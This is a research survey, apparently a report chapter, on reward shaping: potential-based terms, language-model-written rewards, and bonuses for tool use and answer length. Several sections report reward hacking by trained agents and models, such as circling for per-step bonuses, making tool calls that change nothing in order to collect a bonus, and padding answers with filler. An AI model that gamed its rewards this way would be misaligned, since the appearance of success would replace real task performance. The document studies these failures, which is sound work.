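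The potential-based version did not quite keep the theoretical guarantee. Training used a discount factor of 0.99, but the discounted shaping term made learning unstable, so Jeon and colleagues set the discount inside that term to 1. The result can be split into two parts:

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[0.99\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + 0.01\,\Phi(s')$$

The part in brackets has the form the theorem requires. The rest is a direct reward for good posture, at a hundredth of the weight. This design gives up strict invariance for faster and more stable training, but keeps most of the cancellation.

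Engineers may also prefer direct rewards because they want to change which policy is best. The robot's target body height was 0.60 metres, and its average height was 0.596 metres with direct shaping and 0.639 metres with potential-based shaping. Potential-based shaping is fine if the height term is only a hint to speed up learning, but direct shaping is the better choice if the robot needs to run at 0.60 metres.

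The guarantee applies to the task reward, which is often incomplete in robotics. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) removed a penalty on waist rotation while training another simulated humanoid. The robot then walked with its waist twisted to the 45-degree limit at every step. It logged a higher reward than the corrected policy (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often (in 2.8% of cases against 5.3%). Potential-based shaping would have preserved whatever policy was best under that faulty reward. Bora fixed the problem by giving the robot a target waist angle and rewarding it for reaching that angle.

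*Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) reports that engineers usually define each reward term and tune its weight by hand, and lists potential-based rewards as a way to make this easier. But potential-based rewards do not fix a badly designed term. *MAPL* (2026) reports that adding potential-based shaping to locomotion rewards written by a language model often made training unstable or stopped progress early, although it helped with the paper's own rewards.

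### Bonuses paid once and bonuses paid at every step

Language models now write reward functions for other agents, and some of their mistakes resemble the boat race. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write shaping rewards for small grid worlds. In one of them, DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The agents were trained with PPO, the reinforcement learning method that GRPO is based on. They almost never reached the goal with the task reward alone.

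One of Haiku's functions gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, so 50 steps earned as much as a task reward of 1. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding. The other common failure was misunderstanding the environment, such as by attaching a bonus to the wrong action number. Bonuses too small to help were rarer.

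The main remedy for flooding in these experiments was to give each bonus only once, when the agent first reaches a milestone. The agent then can't increase its reward by picking up the same key again or by taking longer. Such a bonus is not potential-based and can still change which route the agent prefers, but it can add only a limited amount of reward.

Repairs to one reward function show the difference. The first version gave one-time bonuses of 0.2 for getting the key and 0.25 for opening the door, but also 0.01 for each step spent holding the key. Holding the key for 25 steps therefore earned as much as opening the door. The agent succeeded in 29% of the 500 episodes in a trial run. Haiku then removed the bonus for holding the key and added one for getting further across the grid than before, which raised success to 67%. Larger milestone bonuses and more rewards for exploring raised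 it to 78%.

The final version replaced the exploration rewards with a penalty for going 60 steps without progress. It reached 99%, but after 3,000 episodes of training, so the longer training may explain part of the last increase.

Across ten runs, the average success rates on DoorKey-8×8 were as follows.

| Source of the shaping reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.3% |
| None, with 50% more training | 4.7% |
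| Haiku, first attempt | 58.3% |
| Haiku, revised after seeing only the results | 68.6% |
| Haiku, revised with the results and a list of common failures | 87.6% |
| Haiku, revised with the results, the list and an automatic diagnosis | 97.6% |
| Human designers | 100% |

The first attempts had a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. Most of this variation came from differences between the reward functions, since the standard deviation was only 0.3 points when Wang and colleagues trained ten agents on the same function. The evidence that the full method works better than revising from results alone is fairly strong, but ten runs are too few to show that the automatic diagnosis added anything beyond the list of failures.

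Much of the benefit was also available without revision. When the first prompt described the environment fully and warned against repeated bonuses, first attempts averaged 79.2% for Haiku and, for two stronger models, 91.1% (Claude Opus 5) and 99.5% (DeepSeek V4 Pro). None of the further gains from revision across the three models and two tasks was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

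Shaping did not help everywhere. In LavaGap, where the agent has to cross a room without stepping in lava, agents succeeded 64.4% of the time with the task reward alone. Haiku's first attempts at a bonus lowered this to 38.2%, and revision brought it back only to 54.4%. The task reward was already frequent enough to learn from, so a bonus had less to add.

The automatic diagnosis warned of reward hacking when an agent's average reward was above 0.5 but it succeeded less than 20% of the time. This correctly identified agents that were walking in circles. In two running tasks with no defined success, the program recorded a success rate of zero and raised the warning in every round. Haiku responded by removing parts of the reward that had been helping.

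### From simulated agents to language models

Diagnosing a wrong reward requires a measure of success separate from the training reward, and simulators usually provide one. Researchers can measure how long a commute takes or check whether an agent reached the goal, then compare the result with the reward the agent was maximising. They can also repeat a run many times with one term of the reward changed. The evidence is therefore strong that a wrong reward can cause the failures described here, and that the form of a bonus matters as well as its size. For language models, researchers can do a similar check on mathematics problems with known answers, but it is much harder for qualities such as a suitable tone.

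The lesson about repeated bonuses applies fairly directly to tool calls. A bonus for each call encourages a model to make more calls, much as a bonus for each step encourages an agent to keep walking. A bonus for calling the tool at least once has a fixed limit, like a milestone bonus, but it is still a blanket bonus if it applies to every question.

Other results are harder to transfer to language models because training starts from a different point. The agents trained by Pan, Jeon, Wang and their colleagues learned from scratch, so their habits came from the reward and the simulator. A pretrained language model already has habits that a bonus can make more common, and a KL penalty may keep it near its starting point. The network sizes at which Pan and colleagues saw abrupt shifts therefore don't indicate the size at which a language model might show one.

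These agents also trained on one task at a time. An agent trained only on DoorKey never encounters a situation where the developer did not intend the bonus to apply, so its results cannot show the kind of spillover that OpenAI found with creature metaphors.

In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning. They argue that large pretrained models have not removed these failures and can make them worse. They chose the accounts for being surprising, so the collection shows that such failures still occur but not how often.

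## Experiments that pay models for using tools

Tool use suits experiments on language models because a program can count the calls and check the answers, and researchers can run the same model with and without the tool. In the experiments so far, bonuses have raised tool use quickly, but the extra calls have often helped little.

### Calls that run and achieve nothing

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Screenshots or Tools?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to operate desktop software. The model can look at screenshots, click and type, or call a text-based tool, for example to set a spreadsheet cell to 100. Before this training, it called a tool on only 55 of 309 test tasks, although a suitable tool existed for 230.

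Fan and colleagues gave a bonus of 0.1 to each tool call that ran without an error, was of a kind that can change something, and did not repeat an earlier call in the same attempt. A call could earn the bonus even if the task failed. They added the bonus to the advantage of the individual step, after group normalisation. If they had added it to the task reward instead, it would have had almost no effect (about 0.0001), because each attempt's reward is spread over as many as 50 steps. The bonus they added was larger than the task's contribution to the advantage, which was about 0.07 per step.

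Within 23 updates, the agent's rate of using spreadsheet tools rose from 0.03 to 0.33. The rate was almost as high when the agent always chose its most probable action, so random sampling alone did not explain the increase. But on 48 tasks it had not trained on, the agent did not learn to reliably solve any that it had failed before. Seven of these 48 were spreadsheet tasks suited to tools, and accuracy on them did not change either.

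Between 98% and 100% of the tool calls ran without an error, but many calls to the harder tools did not do what the task required. All 23 find-and-replace calls failed in this way, as did all 16 calls to convert a file's format. To find and replace text, the agent has to write a pattern that matches the text it wants to change. If the pattern matches nothing, the tool changes nothing but still returns a success message because the command was valid, so the agent gets no warning that the edit is missing. The bonus also counted any call that ran without an error as a success, so it reinforced calls that changed nothing as strongly as useful ones.

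An outcome gate would have only partly fixed this problem, because the agent could still make an empty call, do the edit with the mouse and collect the bonus. A gate also cannot reinforce correct calls that the agent never makes. Fan and colleagues also tried training the agent to imitate its own better tool-using steps and putting instructions for the tools in the prompt. Like the bonus, both methods raised tool use without raising accuracy. The researchers conclude that the agent needs examples of correct calls more than it needs a different reward.

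The evidence that the bonus changed tool use is fairly strong, because the change was large and training on the task reward alone produced no comparable change. The evidence on accuracy is weaker, because Fan and colleagues trained each configuration only once and the run with the bonus used only 24 tasks. Training on the task reward alone did not improve accuracy on new tasks either, so the bonus may not have prevented any improvement. Released models also make calls that run but don't serve the tool's purpose, as when GPT-5.1 used a browser as a calculator.

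### Gain and harm from the same calls

A tool can correct some answers and spoil others, and overall accuracy gives only the net effect. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* separates the two for a tool that crops an image and zooms in. It tests each trained model twice on the same questions, once with the tool switched off and once with it available. Call gain is the share of all questions that the model gets wrong with the tool off and right after calling it. Call harm is the share that it gets right with the tool off and wrong after calling it. Each is a product of three probabilities:

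$$\text{call gain} = P(\text{fail})\;P(\text{call}\mid\text{fail})\;P(\text{right}\mid\text{call, fail})$$

$$\text{call harm} = P(\text{solve})\;P(\text{call}\mid\text{solve})\;P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{call, solve})$$

"Fail" and "solve" refer to the model's answer with the tool off. The first factor is the share of questions of that kind, the second is how often the model calls the tool on them, and the third is how often the call changes the result. Two more terms cover questions where the result changes without a call, because the tool's description in the prompt can affect the answer.

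Compared with a reward for correctness alone, the study's outcome-gated bonus of 0.1 raised both measures in Qwen2.5-VL, which had no earlier training with this tool. This was mainly because the model called the tool more often, both on questions it would have failed and on questions it could already solve. Its success rate on the questions it would have failed improved only modestly.

Rough arithmetic shows why calling the tool more often raises both the gain and the harm. After training for correctness alone, Qwen2.5-VL solved about 63% of the questions with the tool off. When it called the tool, it corrected about 13% of the answers it would otherwise have got wrong and spoiled about 4% of those it would have got right. If it called the tool on half the questions in each group, the gain would be 2.4 percentage points and the harm 1.4. Calling it on every question would double these to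 about 4.9 and 2.8. Calling it only on questions the model would otherwise fail would give the full gain with no harm, but a blanket bonus does not teach the model to identify those questions.

Qwen3-VL, a newer model that had already trained with the tool, behaved much the same with and without the bonus. A bonus may therefore matter less once a model's pattern of tool use is established.

On three of the study's tests, Qwen2.5-VL trained for correctness alone still failed 370 questions that it had failed from the start, with or without the tool. It had not called the tool on 271 of them, and two of the researchers judged that it should have in 82 of the 100 they sampled. It had called the tool on the other 99 questions, but zoomed in on the wrong area in 52 and misread the right area in 37. A bonus for calling the tool addresses only the missing calls, and those calls may still not lead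 to the right answer.

*Diversity Over Frequency* also used zooming as the tool, and trained the model on questions about the positions of objects in three dimensions. An outcome-gated bonus drove tool use to 100% with little gain. The table compares that run with the alternatives on 3DSRBench, which tests the skill the model trained on, and CV-Bench-3D, which tests depth perception more generally.

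| Training | Answers that zoom, at the end | 3DSRBench | CV-Bench-3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 20% | 54.5% | 77.6% |
| Correctness only | About 2% | 59.2% | 76.7% |
| Correctness plus the bonus | 100% | 59.9% | 74.5% |
| Correctness plus a term for varied sampling | About 3% | 62.9% | 78.8% |

The model trained with the bonus scored 0.7 points higher than the model without it on the first test and 2.2 points lower on the second. The gain is small enough that another training run might reverse it. A comparison partway through training suggests that the extra calls added so little because the model was mostly zooming in on the same places again. It zoomed about three times as often as the model without the bonus, but its zooms on a given question overlapped about as much (0.557 against 0.554, where 1 means identical areas).

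Zooming was still useful during training. A model that could never zoom reached only 58.1% on 3DSRBench, and the term for varied sampling did not help it. The paper concludes that early tool use helps the model learn even if it later stops using the tool. If so, the share of answers that use a tool is a poor measure of what the tool contributed.

### Measuring need with paired runs

Mao and colleagues tried to direct the bonus to questions where a tool helps. Their model could call tools to read text, find or count objects, or estimate depth, and it could also crop and rotate images. They first taught it to use these tools through supervised training. They ran this model on the training questions, first without tools and then with tools available, and used the results to sort the questions into three groups.

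| Group | 16 answers with tools off | 8 answers with tools available | Bonus weight | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong need | At most 8 correct | At least 2 correct with a tool, at most 1 without | 0.5 | 34% |
| Weak need | At most 8 correct | Exactly 1 correct with a tool | 0.2 | 26% |
| Ordinary | 9 to 15 correct | Not run | 0 | 40% |

They left out questions that the model always answered correctly without tools, and hard questions where tools showed no clear benefit. The full reward was

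$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + w\,R_{\text{tool}} - 0.05\max(0,\,n-6)$$

Here $R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer, $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 for a valid format, $w$ is the weight in the table and $n$ is the number of tool calls. $R_{\text{tool}}$ is 1 if the answer is correct, the model used at least one tool and no call ended in an error. A correct, well-formatted answer without a tool earns 1.2 on any question. With a tool, it earns 1.7 on a question with strong need, 1.4 on one with weak need and 1.2 on an ordinary one.

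The last term penalises only the seventh and later calls, and it applied to 0.15% of the answers during training. The reward therefore removes the incentive to make needless calls on ordinary questions but does not discourage such calls.

The measurement covered 118,724 questions with tools off and 51,773 with tools available, with about 2.3 million answers in total. It took 716 GPU-hours, about 40% of the computation for one reinforcement learning run. The second stage, where the model had to run real tools, used most of those hours. A developer can spread this computation over several runs by reusing the labels.

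The rule can classify a question as needing a tool when the model is only in the habit of calling one. Suppose the model calls a tool on a question whenever it can, but is right 40% of the time with or without it. All eight of its answers in the second stage would then use a tool, so none could be correct without one. The question would have about a three in four chance of passing the first stage and getting the full weight of 0.5, even though the tool doesn't improve accuracy.

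Mao and colleagues argue that a model able to answer directly will do so at this point, because it is not yet rewarded for using tools. But supervised training had just taught the model to use tools, mainly on questions it used to fail, so it could plausibly call them on hard questions out of habit. Comparing the model's overall accuracy in the two stages would avoid the problem, but the rule uses the first stage only as a filter.

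The rule for the weak-need group is looser because it doesn't limit how many of the eight answers can be correct without a tool. If the model uses a tool half the time and is right 30% of the time with or without it, almost four in ten questions would get the 0.2 weight by chance, and another one in four would get the full weight.

### The same bonus everywhere, or only where it helps

To test whether the placement of the bonus mattered, Mao and colleagues trained a variant with a bonus weight of 0.2 on every question. This uniform bonus was already outcome-gated. The variant did worse than the model with the need-conditioned bonus on all nine benchmarks. The table gives results for three of them, the average accuracy on eight, and the error on the ninth, an object-counting test.

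| Model | V\* | MME-RealWorld-CN | ArxivQA | Average of eight | Counting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.5 | 57.4 | 58.3 | 68.9 | 44.70 |
| After supervised training | 77.0 | 54.4 | 66.9 | 70.1 | 15.77 |
| Then the uniform bonus | 77.0 | 50.6 | 69.1 | 70.5 | 12.16 |
| Then the need-conditioned bonus | 85.9 | 68.7 | 74.5 | 77.6 | 11.56 |

Training with the uniform bonus left average accuracy almost unchanged. It had no effect on scores on V\*, a test of fine detail. On MME-RealWorld-CN, a test of real-world scenes, the trained model scored lower than both its starting point and the original model. It also made more pointless tool calls, such as displaying the same image again or rotating it for no reason.

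The counting test was an exception, with nearly equal results for the two bonuses. The model with the need-conditioned bonus used the counting tool on every question in that test, so a bonus for using tools would probably be misplaced on few of them. Both models also did better than the counting tool alone, which had an error of 14.76.

The harm on the other tests fits the break-even calculation, in which an outcome gate protects accuracy least on questions the model already answers well. Group normalisation probably increased the harm, because it magnifies a bonus when every answer in a group is correct. If a model answers a question correctly 15 times out of 16, all eight answers are correct in about 60% of groups of eight. Ordinary questions made up 40% of the training set, and the KL penalty was very weak (coefficient 0.001).

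Mao and colleagues attribute the improvement to conditioning the bonus on measured need. The comparison supports this only in part, because the size of the bonus and its placement changed together. The need-conditioned version removed the bonus from ordinary questions and raised it from 0.2 to 0.5 on questions with strong need. The average bonus offered per question was nearly the same (0.22 against 0.20), so a larger overall bonus is an unlikely explanation. But the larger bonus on questions with strong need may explain much of the improvement.

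Training with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0 would test the effect of removing the bonus only from ordinary questions. Weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 would test the effect of the larger bonus. Another useful control would assign the original weights to questions at random, to test whether measuring need mattered.

The results also lack test scores for the run with no tool bonus, in which tool calls fell to zero. The need-conditioned bonus clearly beat the uniform one, but without those scores, how much it would gain over no bonus is unknown. The run with no bonus may still have learned the task, since a model in *Diversity Over Frequency* improved on its training task even though it almost stopped using its tool.

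Each reported score comes from a single training run, and all the scores for one reward come from the same trained model. A bad run would lower them together, so agreement across the nine benchmarks is weaker evidence than it seems. The reported standard deviations of 0.17 to 0.99 come from sampling one model's answers repeatedly, so they don't measure how much scores would vary between training runs.

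Mao and colleagues also applied the need-conditioned training to a weaker starting model, which had copied a larger model's use of tools. Its average on the eight accuracy tests rose from 61.7 to 76.3, and it beat the variant with the uniform bonus on all eight. The need-conditioned reward has now worked well in two runs, which makes luck a less likely explanation for its success, but the poor result for the uniform bonus still depends on one run.

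Before reinforcement learning, that weaker model also used its cropping tool often but poorly. It cropped images on 54% to 74% of the questions in three high-resolution tests, compared with 35% to 41% for the better starting model, but its accuracy was 8 to 17 points lower. It had learned to guess the coordinates of the crop, as the larger model did, but could not see well enough to guess them correctly. The better model often located the area to crop with a tool that finds objects from a description. Rewarding the weaker model for successful tool use raised its accuracy but did not teach it this method, which it used on at most 0.5% of the questions afterwards.

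### Other ways to decide where to pay

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AdaTooler-V*, give every question a benefit score, $\Delta S$. It is the average accuracy of eight answers with tools minus the average accuracy of eight answers without them. This compares the two conditions directly, so a habit of calling tools does not count as a benefit. The score can also be negative, in which case the reward discourages tool calls. The tool reward is

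$$0.6\,\Delta S\,\exp\!\left(-2\left(\frac{n-n_{\max}}{n_{\max}}\right)^2\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of calls and $n_{\max}$ is the most allowed. On a question with a benefit score of 0.5, it is 0.30 for the maximum number of calls and 0.04 for none. It does not depend on the answer being correct, and it keeps growing with each call up to the maximum. The model can therefore gain by making more calls than the question needs.

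The scores came from a model with 72 billion parameters, while the model in training had 7 billion. Since the larger model may be able to answer a question without a tool, the score can be near zero or negative even when the smaller model needs one. The score can also be too high if the larger model makes better use of what the tool returns.

Mao and colleagues successfully trained their weaker starting model on labels measured on a different model, which suggests that labels can sometimes transfer. But both were versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model. Scoring all of the roughly 300,000 training questions in AdaTooler-V would take about 4.8 million answers from the larger model, so this approach doesn't obviously take less compute than measuring need on the model in training.

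The scores are also noisy. If a model is right half the time with or without tools, two averages of eight answers will differ by chance on about 80% of questions. These errors are as likely to be negative as positive, so they should partly cancel when the model cannot tell the mislabelled questions apart. Errors in the labels used by Mao and colleagues cannot cancel this way, because none of their weights is negative.

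With this reward, Wang and colleagues raised the average score on four benchmarks to 69.9%, compared with 67.6% for ordinary GRPO. They did not test a uniform bonus, so it is unclear whether the benefit score mattered or whether any reward for using tools would have helped. Lowering the weight of the tool reward from 0.6 to 0.2 reduced the average to 68.5%, so more than half of the gain depended on that weight, unless the difference was due to chance.

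CodeDance, another model that solves visual problems with tools, avoids separate measurements. GRPO already samples a group of answers for each question during training. According to Mao and colleagues, CodeDance adjusts the incentive for using tools based on how many answers in the current group are correct and whether the tool calls run. This requires no extra answers, and the estimate stays up to date as the model improves.

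This is open to Mao and colleagues' objection that tools don't necessarily help on difficult questions. In their data, the model got 51,773 questions right at most half the time without tools, but only 14,941 of those ended up in the two groups with a bonus. Their measure of need is imperfect, but a bonus based on difficulty alone would probably have gone to many questions where tools did not help. They also object that a call can run without producing useful evidence, as happened with the computer-use agent's empty calls.

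*ARCHER* (Dixit, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses reference solutions to decide when a model should use a calculator. It converts written solutions to mathematics problems into sequences of actions, turning calculations marked in the text into calculator calls. During reinforcement learning, the reward encourages calculator use if the reference solution contains a calculator call and discourages it otherwise. The reward also depends on whether the model's calls are valid and agree with the calculator's output, so it partly measures how well the model uses the tool.

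Using reference solutions to decide when a tool is needed takes little work if a dataset already has suitable ones, but writing them for a new kind of task could be expensive. The main flaw is that a reference solution records how one person solved the problem. If it marks 48 ÷ 2 as a calculation, the reward treats the calculator as necessary even for a model that never gets such calculations wrong. The complete method beat the strongest tool-using alternative by an average of 5.5 percentage points across five models, but it changed the supervised training as well as the reward, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the conditional tool reward.

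In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) address the opposite problem, in which models call a search engine or run Python code when they could answer directly. In ordinary training, the model produces few answers without tools, so there is little evidence of what it can do without them. The researchers therefore switched the tools off for at least two of the 16 answers in every group.

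They then reduced the reward for correct answers that used more tool calls than necessary. Let $d$ be the share of wrong answers in the group, $c$ the number of calls in an answer, and $c_{\min}$ the fewest calls in any correct answer. The answer's reward is multiplied by

$$d + (1-d)\,e^{-(c-c_{\min})}$$

If 12 of the 16 answers in a group are correct and one of those used no tools, a correct answer with two tool calls earns only 0.35. If only two answers are correct, one with no calls and one with two, the one with two calls still earns 0.89. The penalty is therefore mild on hard questions, where the model may need to experiment with tools.

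However, this reward can discourage the use of a tool that helps. Suppose half the answers in a group make one call and are right 80% of the time, while the other half make none and are right 50% of the time. About 65% of the group's answers are correct, and a correct answer with a call earns 0.59. Answers with a call earn 0.47 on average and answers without one earn 0.50, so training favours not using the tool, even though it raises accuracy by 30 percentage points. The formula treats a question as solvable without tools if even one attempt without them succeeds, even if most fail.

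A 7-billion-parameter model trained with Chen and colleagues' method averaged 58.2 over nine benchmarks, compared with 54.2 for GRPO, and made an average of 1.48 tool calls instead of 1.81. Removing the reward adjustment raised the number of calls on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, from 1.99 to 3.49 and lowered the score from 54.1 to 51.2. Chen and colleagues did not test removing only the forced tool-free attempts, so the separate contribution of those attempts is unclear.

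The reduction in tool calls came entirely from questions that require looking up facts. On the mathematics tests, the model averaged 0.99 calls, compared with 0.96 with GRPO. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the original model scored 90.2% without tools. The trained model scored 92.0% and still made about one call per problem. Training shortened long searches but did not teach the model to skip the tool on easy problems. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks mostly contain hard questions, and that measuring needless tool use properly would require questions ranging from easy to hard.

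| Method | Evidence of need | Extra cost | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | The starting model, with tools off and then available | About 2.3 million answers, 716 GPU-hours | Mistakes habit or chance for need, and the labels go out of date |
| Wang and colleagues | A larger model, with and without tools | About 4.8 million answers from the larger model | The larger model needs tools on different questions |
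| CodeDance | Accuracy of the current group | No separate measurement | Confuses difficulty with benefit |
| Dixit and colleagues | Calculator steps in a reference solution | Annotated solutions | Reflects the solution's author instead of the model |
| Chen and colleagues | Tool-free attempts in the current group | At least 2 of every 16 answers | Discourages useful tools when a direct answer sometimes succeeds |

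The published scores are not enough to rank these methods. On V\*, for example, AdaTooler-V scored 89.8%, the model trained by Mao and colleagues 85.9% and CodeDance 84.8%, but the three models were trained with different data and tools, and did not all start from the same model. A fair comparison would require training copies of one model on the same questions and changing only the rule for where the bonus applies.

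## Experiments that reward long or short answers

Length is a good test case for shaping terms. A program can measure it exactly by counting tokens. Every answer has a length, so a length reward can affect every group of samples. Developers also have reasons to want both longer and shorter answers. More reasoning can turn a wrong answer into a right one, but on an easy question it may only waste time and computing power.

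In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 answers to each question in two sets of mathematics problems and compared each answer's length with the lengths of the correct answers to the same question. On questions that a model got right between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy was highest for answers near the average length of a correct answer and lower for much shorter or longer ones. Length made little difference on easier and harder questions.

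This evidence has limits. The models answered between 72% and 94% of the easy questions correctly all 64 times, so accuracy on those questions could not vary with length. Each combination of model and test had only 20 to 82 questions in the middle group. A wrong answer may also be long because the model was stuck, in which case stopping the model earlier would not have made the answer right.

### Paying for longer reasoning

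Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, added a length bonus because training had shortened their model's reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model gave yes-or-no verdicts for Netflix. Its tasks included judging whether a user's query broke sensitivity guidelines and whether a recommended title answered the query. When they rewarded only correct verdicts, the reasoning became much shorter after about 70 updates. They suggest that guessing earned at least as much reward as reasoning, similar to answering from text in the learning trap for visual tools.

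They then tried three length rewards. The first simply grew with length, and the model wrote repetitive nonsense until it reached the limit of 8,192 tokens. The second penalised answers for falling short of a target of 1,000 tokens. With $c$ equal to 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and $L$ the length, it was

$$r = c + \lambda \min(0,\, L - 1000)$$

The model now wrote nearly 1,000 tokens, but they were mostly filler followed by a guess. The third reward paid for length only when the verdict was correct and the answer was shorter than the target:

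$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \lambda L & \text{if correct and } L < 1000 \\ c & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here λ was 0.0002, so the bonus could reach about 0.2. The table gives macro-F1, which averages the separate scores for "yes" and "no" cases so that the rarer verdict counts as much as the more common one.

| Training | Query task | Tokens | Title task | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.805 | 300 | 0.539 | 280 |
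| Correctness only | 0.749 | 170 | 0.519 | 150 |
| Plus a plain length bonus | 0.210 | 8,192 | 0.185 | 8,192 |
| Plus a target length | 0.760 | 990 | 0.525 | 950 |
| Plus a bonus for correct answers only | 0.851 | 980 | 0.572 | 960 |

The last two rewards are similar. Adding 0.2 to every reward has no effect under GRPO, and if λ was the same, it turns the target penalty into a bonus of 0.0002 per token, up to 0.2, for both right and wrong answers. The third reward differs only in its outcome gate, which limits the bonus to right answers, and in withdrawing the bonus at 1,000 tokens. Since the two models wrote answers of almost the same length, the gate is the likelier reason for the better verdicts. When all eight answers in a group are wrong, the target reward distinguishes them only by length, and group normalisation turns those differences into full-sized advantages for longer answers,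 while the gated reward gives no incentive to write more.

The gate still doesn't guarantee that the extra reasoning is useful. Going from 300 to 999 tokens raises the reward for a correct verdict from 1.06 to 1.2, so the average reward rises slightly even if accuracy falls from 80% to 71%.

The comparison with correctness-only training also has a weakness, because the reward is based on accuracy while the table reports macro-F1. If most queries are harmless, a model that labels more of them harmless can gain accuracy and lose macro-F1. On the query task, Dong and colleagues report accuracy only for the last reward (90.6%), so the drop under correctness-only training may partly reflect the choice of measure.

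### How strong a penalty should be

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code tends to make answers longer, so most length terms there are penalties. One common form applies only to correct answers:

$$r = c\left[1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{L - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right)\right]$$

The mean and standard deviation are computed from the lengths of the correct answers to the same prompt, and σ is the sigmoid, a curve that rises from 0 to 1. With the penalty strength α at 1, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.5, one a standard deviation shorter gets 0.73, and one a standard deviation longer gets 0.27. A wrong answer gets 0, so it never scores higher than a correct one.

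Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with this penalty at strengths up to 1. On all four mathematics tests, accuracy was highest at an intermediate strength. Stronger penalties made answers too short. Under weaker penalties, accuracy levelled off or fell as answers grew longer.

Two other ways of controlling length gave the same pattern. One of them, ALP, subtracts a penalty proportional to the answer's length, with a larger penalty on questions the model usually gets right. With ALP, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 24.7% of the problems in AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, using about 6,600 tokens per answer. Without a penalty, it solved 19.5% and used over 12,000 tokens per answer.

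Penalties did not always help. On AIME 2025, which was harder for these models, the same model's accuracy kept rising as its answers got longer, from 13.3% to 21.5%. A 1.7-billion-parameter model did about as well or slightly better without a penalty on the other tests too. The best penalty strength therefore has to be found separately for each model and kind of question.

To learn why very long answers can be less accurate, Nohara and colleagues looked at the most common answer to each problem across many samples. As answers grew longer, the most common answer was correct on more problems, but more of the individual samples differed from it. This pattern held when all runs had the same computing time, and when the limit on answer length in testing rose from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. A developer who takes a majority vote over many answers may therefore want a weaker length penalty than one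 who uses a single answer.

### Two faults in the usual penalty

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, analyse a simpler penalty that gives a correct answer $1 - \gamma L$ and a wrong answer 0. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct, with average length $\bar L$. Before any division by the standard deviation, the advantage of a correct answer is

$$A_i = \left(1 - \frac{n}{G}\right) - \gamma\left(L_i - \frac{n}{G}\,\bar L\right)$$

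The first part is the usual advantage for being correct. The second should compare the answer's length with the average length of the correct answers, but it uses only a fraction $n/G$ of that average. If two of eight answers are correct, with 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, their average is 5,000, but the second part compares each length with 1,250. With γ at 0.0001, the 4,000-token answer loses 0.275 for its length even though it is shorter than average. Peng and colleagues call this dilution of the length baseline.

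The other fault is that γ is the same for every question. Hard questions tend to need long answers, so a penalty strong enough to shorten answers to easy questions may suppress reasoning that hard questions need.

Their repair calculates separate advantages for accuracy and length, and adds them without dividing by the standard deviation of the total reward. The length part is

$$A_i^{\text{len}} = \frac{n}{G}\left(\ell_i - \text{mean of } \ell \text{ over the other correct answers}\right)$$

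where $\ell_i$ is the sigmoid of the answer's standardised length among correct answers. The trainer subtracts β times this from the accuracy advantage, and wrong answers get no length term. In the example, with β at 0.2, the 4,000-token answer gains 0.023 and the 6,000-token answer loses 0.023, next to an accuracy advantage of 0.857 for each. If all eight answers were correct, the factor $n/G$ would be 1 and length would be the only thing left to learn from.

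The first fault matters less under GRPO than the analysis suggests. The gap between the two correct answers is 0.2 whatever the baseline. The low baseline reduces only their average advantage, from 0.75 to 0.375, and dividing by the standard deviation restores nearly all of it (1.69, compared with 1.73 without a penalty). The repair also brings back a familiar problem. Because it standardises lengths, a gap of two tokens between two correct answers counts as much as a gap of 2,000. The factors β and $n/G$ limit the effect.

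The repaired penalty clearly did better than the simple one on two 1.5-billion-parameter models.

| Starting model | Training | GSM8K | AIME 2025 | Average of four tests | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | Correctness only | 85.1% | 25.0% | 68.1% | 6,061 |
| | Simple penalty | 76.1% | 23.3% | 64.6% | 4,747 |
| | Repaired penalty | 85.0% | 26.5% | 68.5% | 4,908 |
| DeepScaleR | Correctness only | 87.2% | 30.8% | 72.5% | 4,182 |
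| | Simple penalty | 77.2% | 27.5% | 68.3% | 2,981 |
| | Repaired penalty | 86.9% | 29.8% | 72.2% | 3,095 |

However, the simple penalty did the most damage on the easiest test. It lowered accuracy by 9 or 10 percentage points on GSM8K and only 2 or 3 on AIME, and it cut the first model's GSM8K answers from 1,921 tokens to 421. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that a fixed penalty is too mild on easy problems. They fit the break-even calculation better, since an outcome gate protects accuracy least where a model is usually right. Group normalisation may have added to the harm, because the run with the simple penalty used GRPO, while the other runs did not divide by the standard deviation. All the training questions came from competitions, so the penalty also reduced accuracy on grade-school problems, a type the model had not seen in this training.

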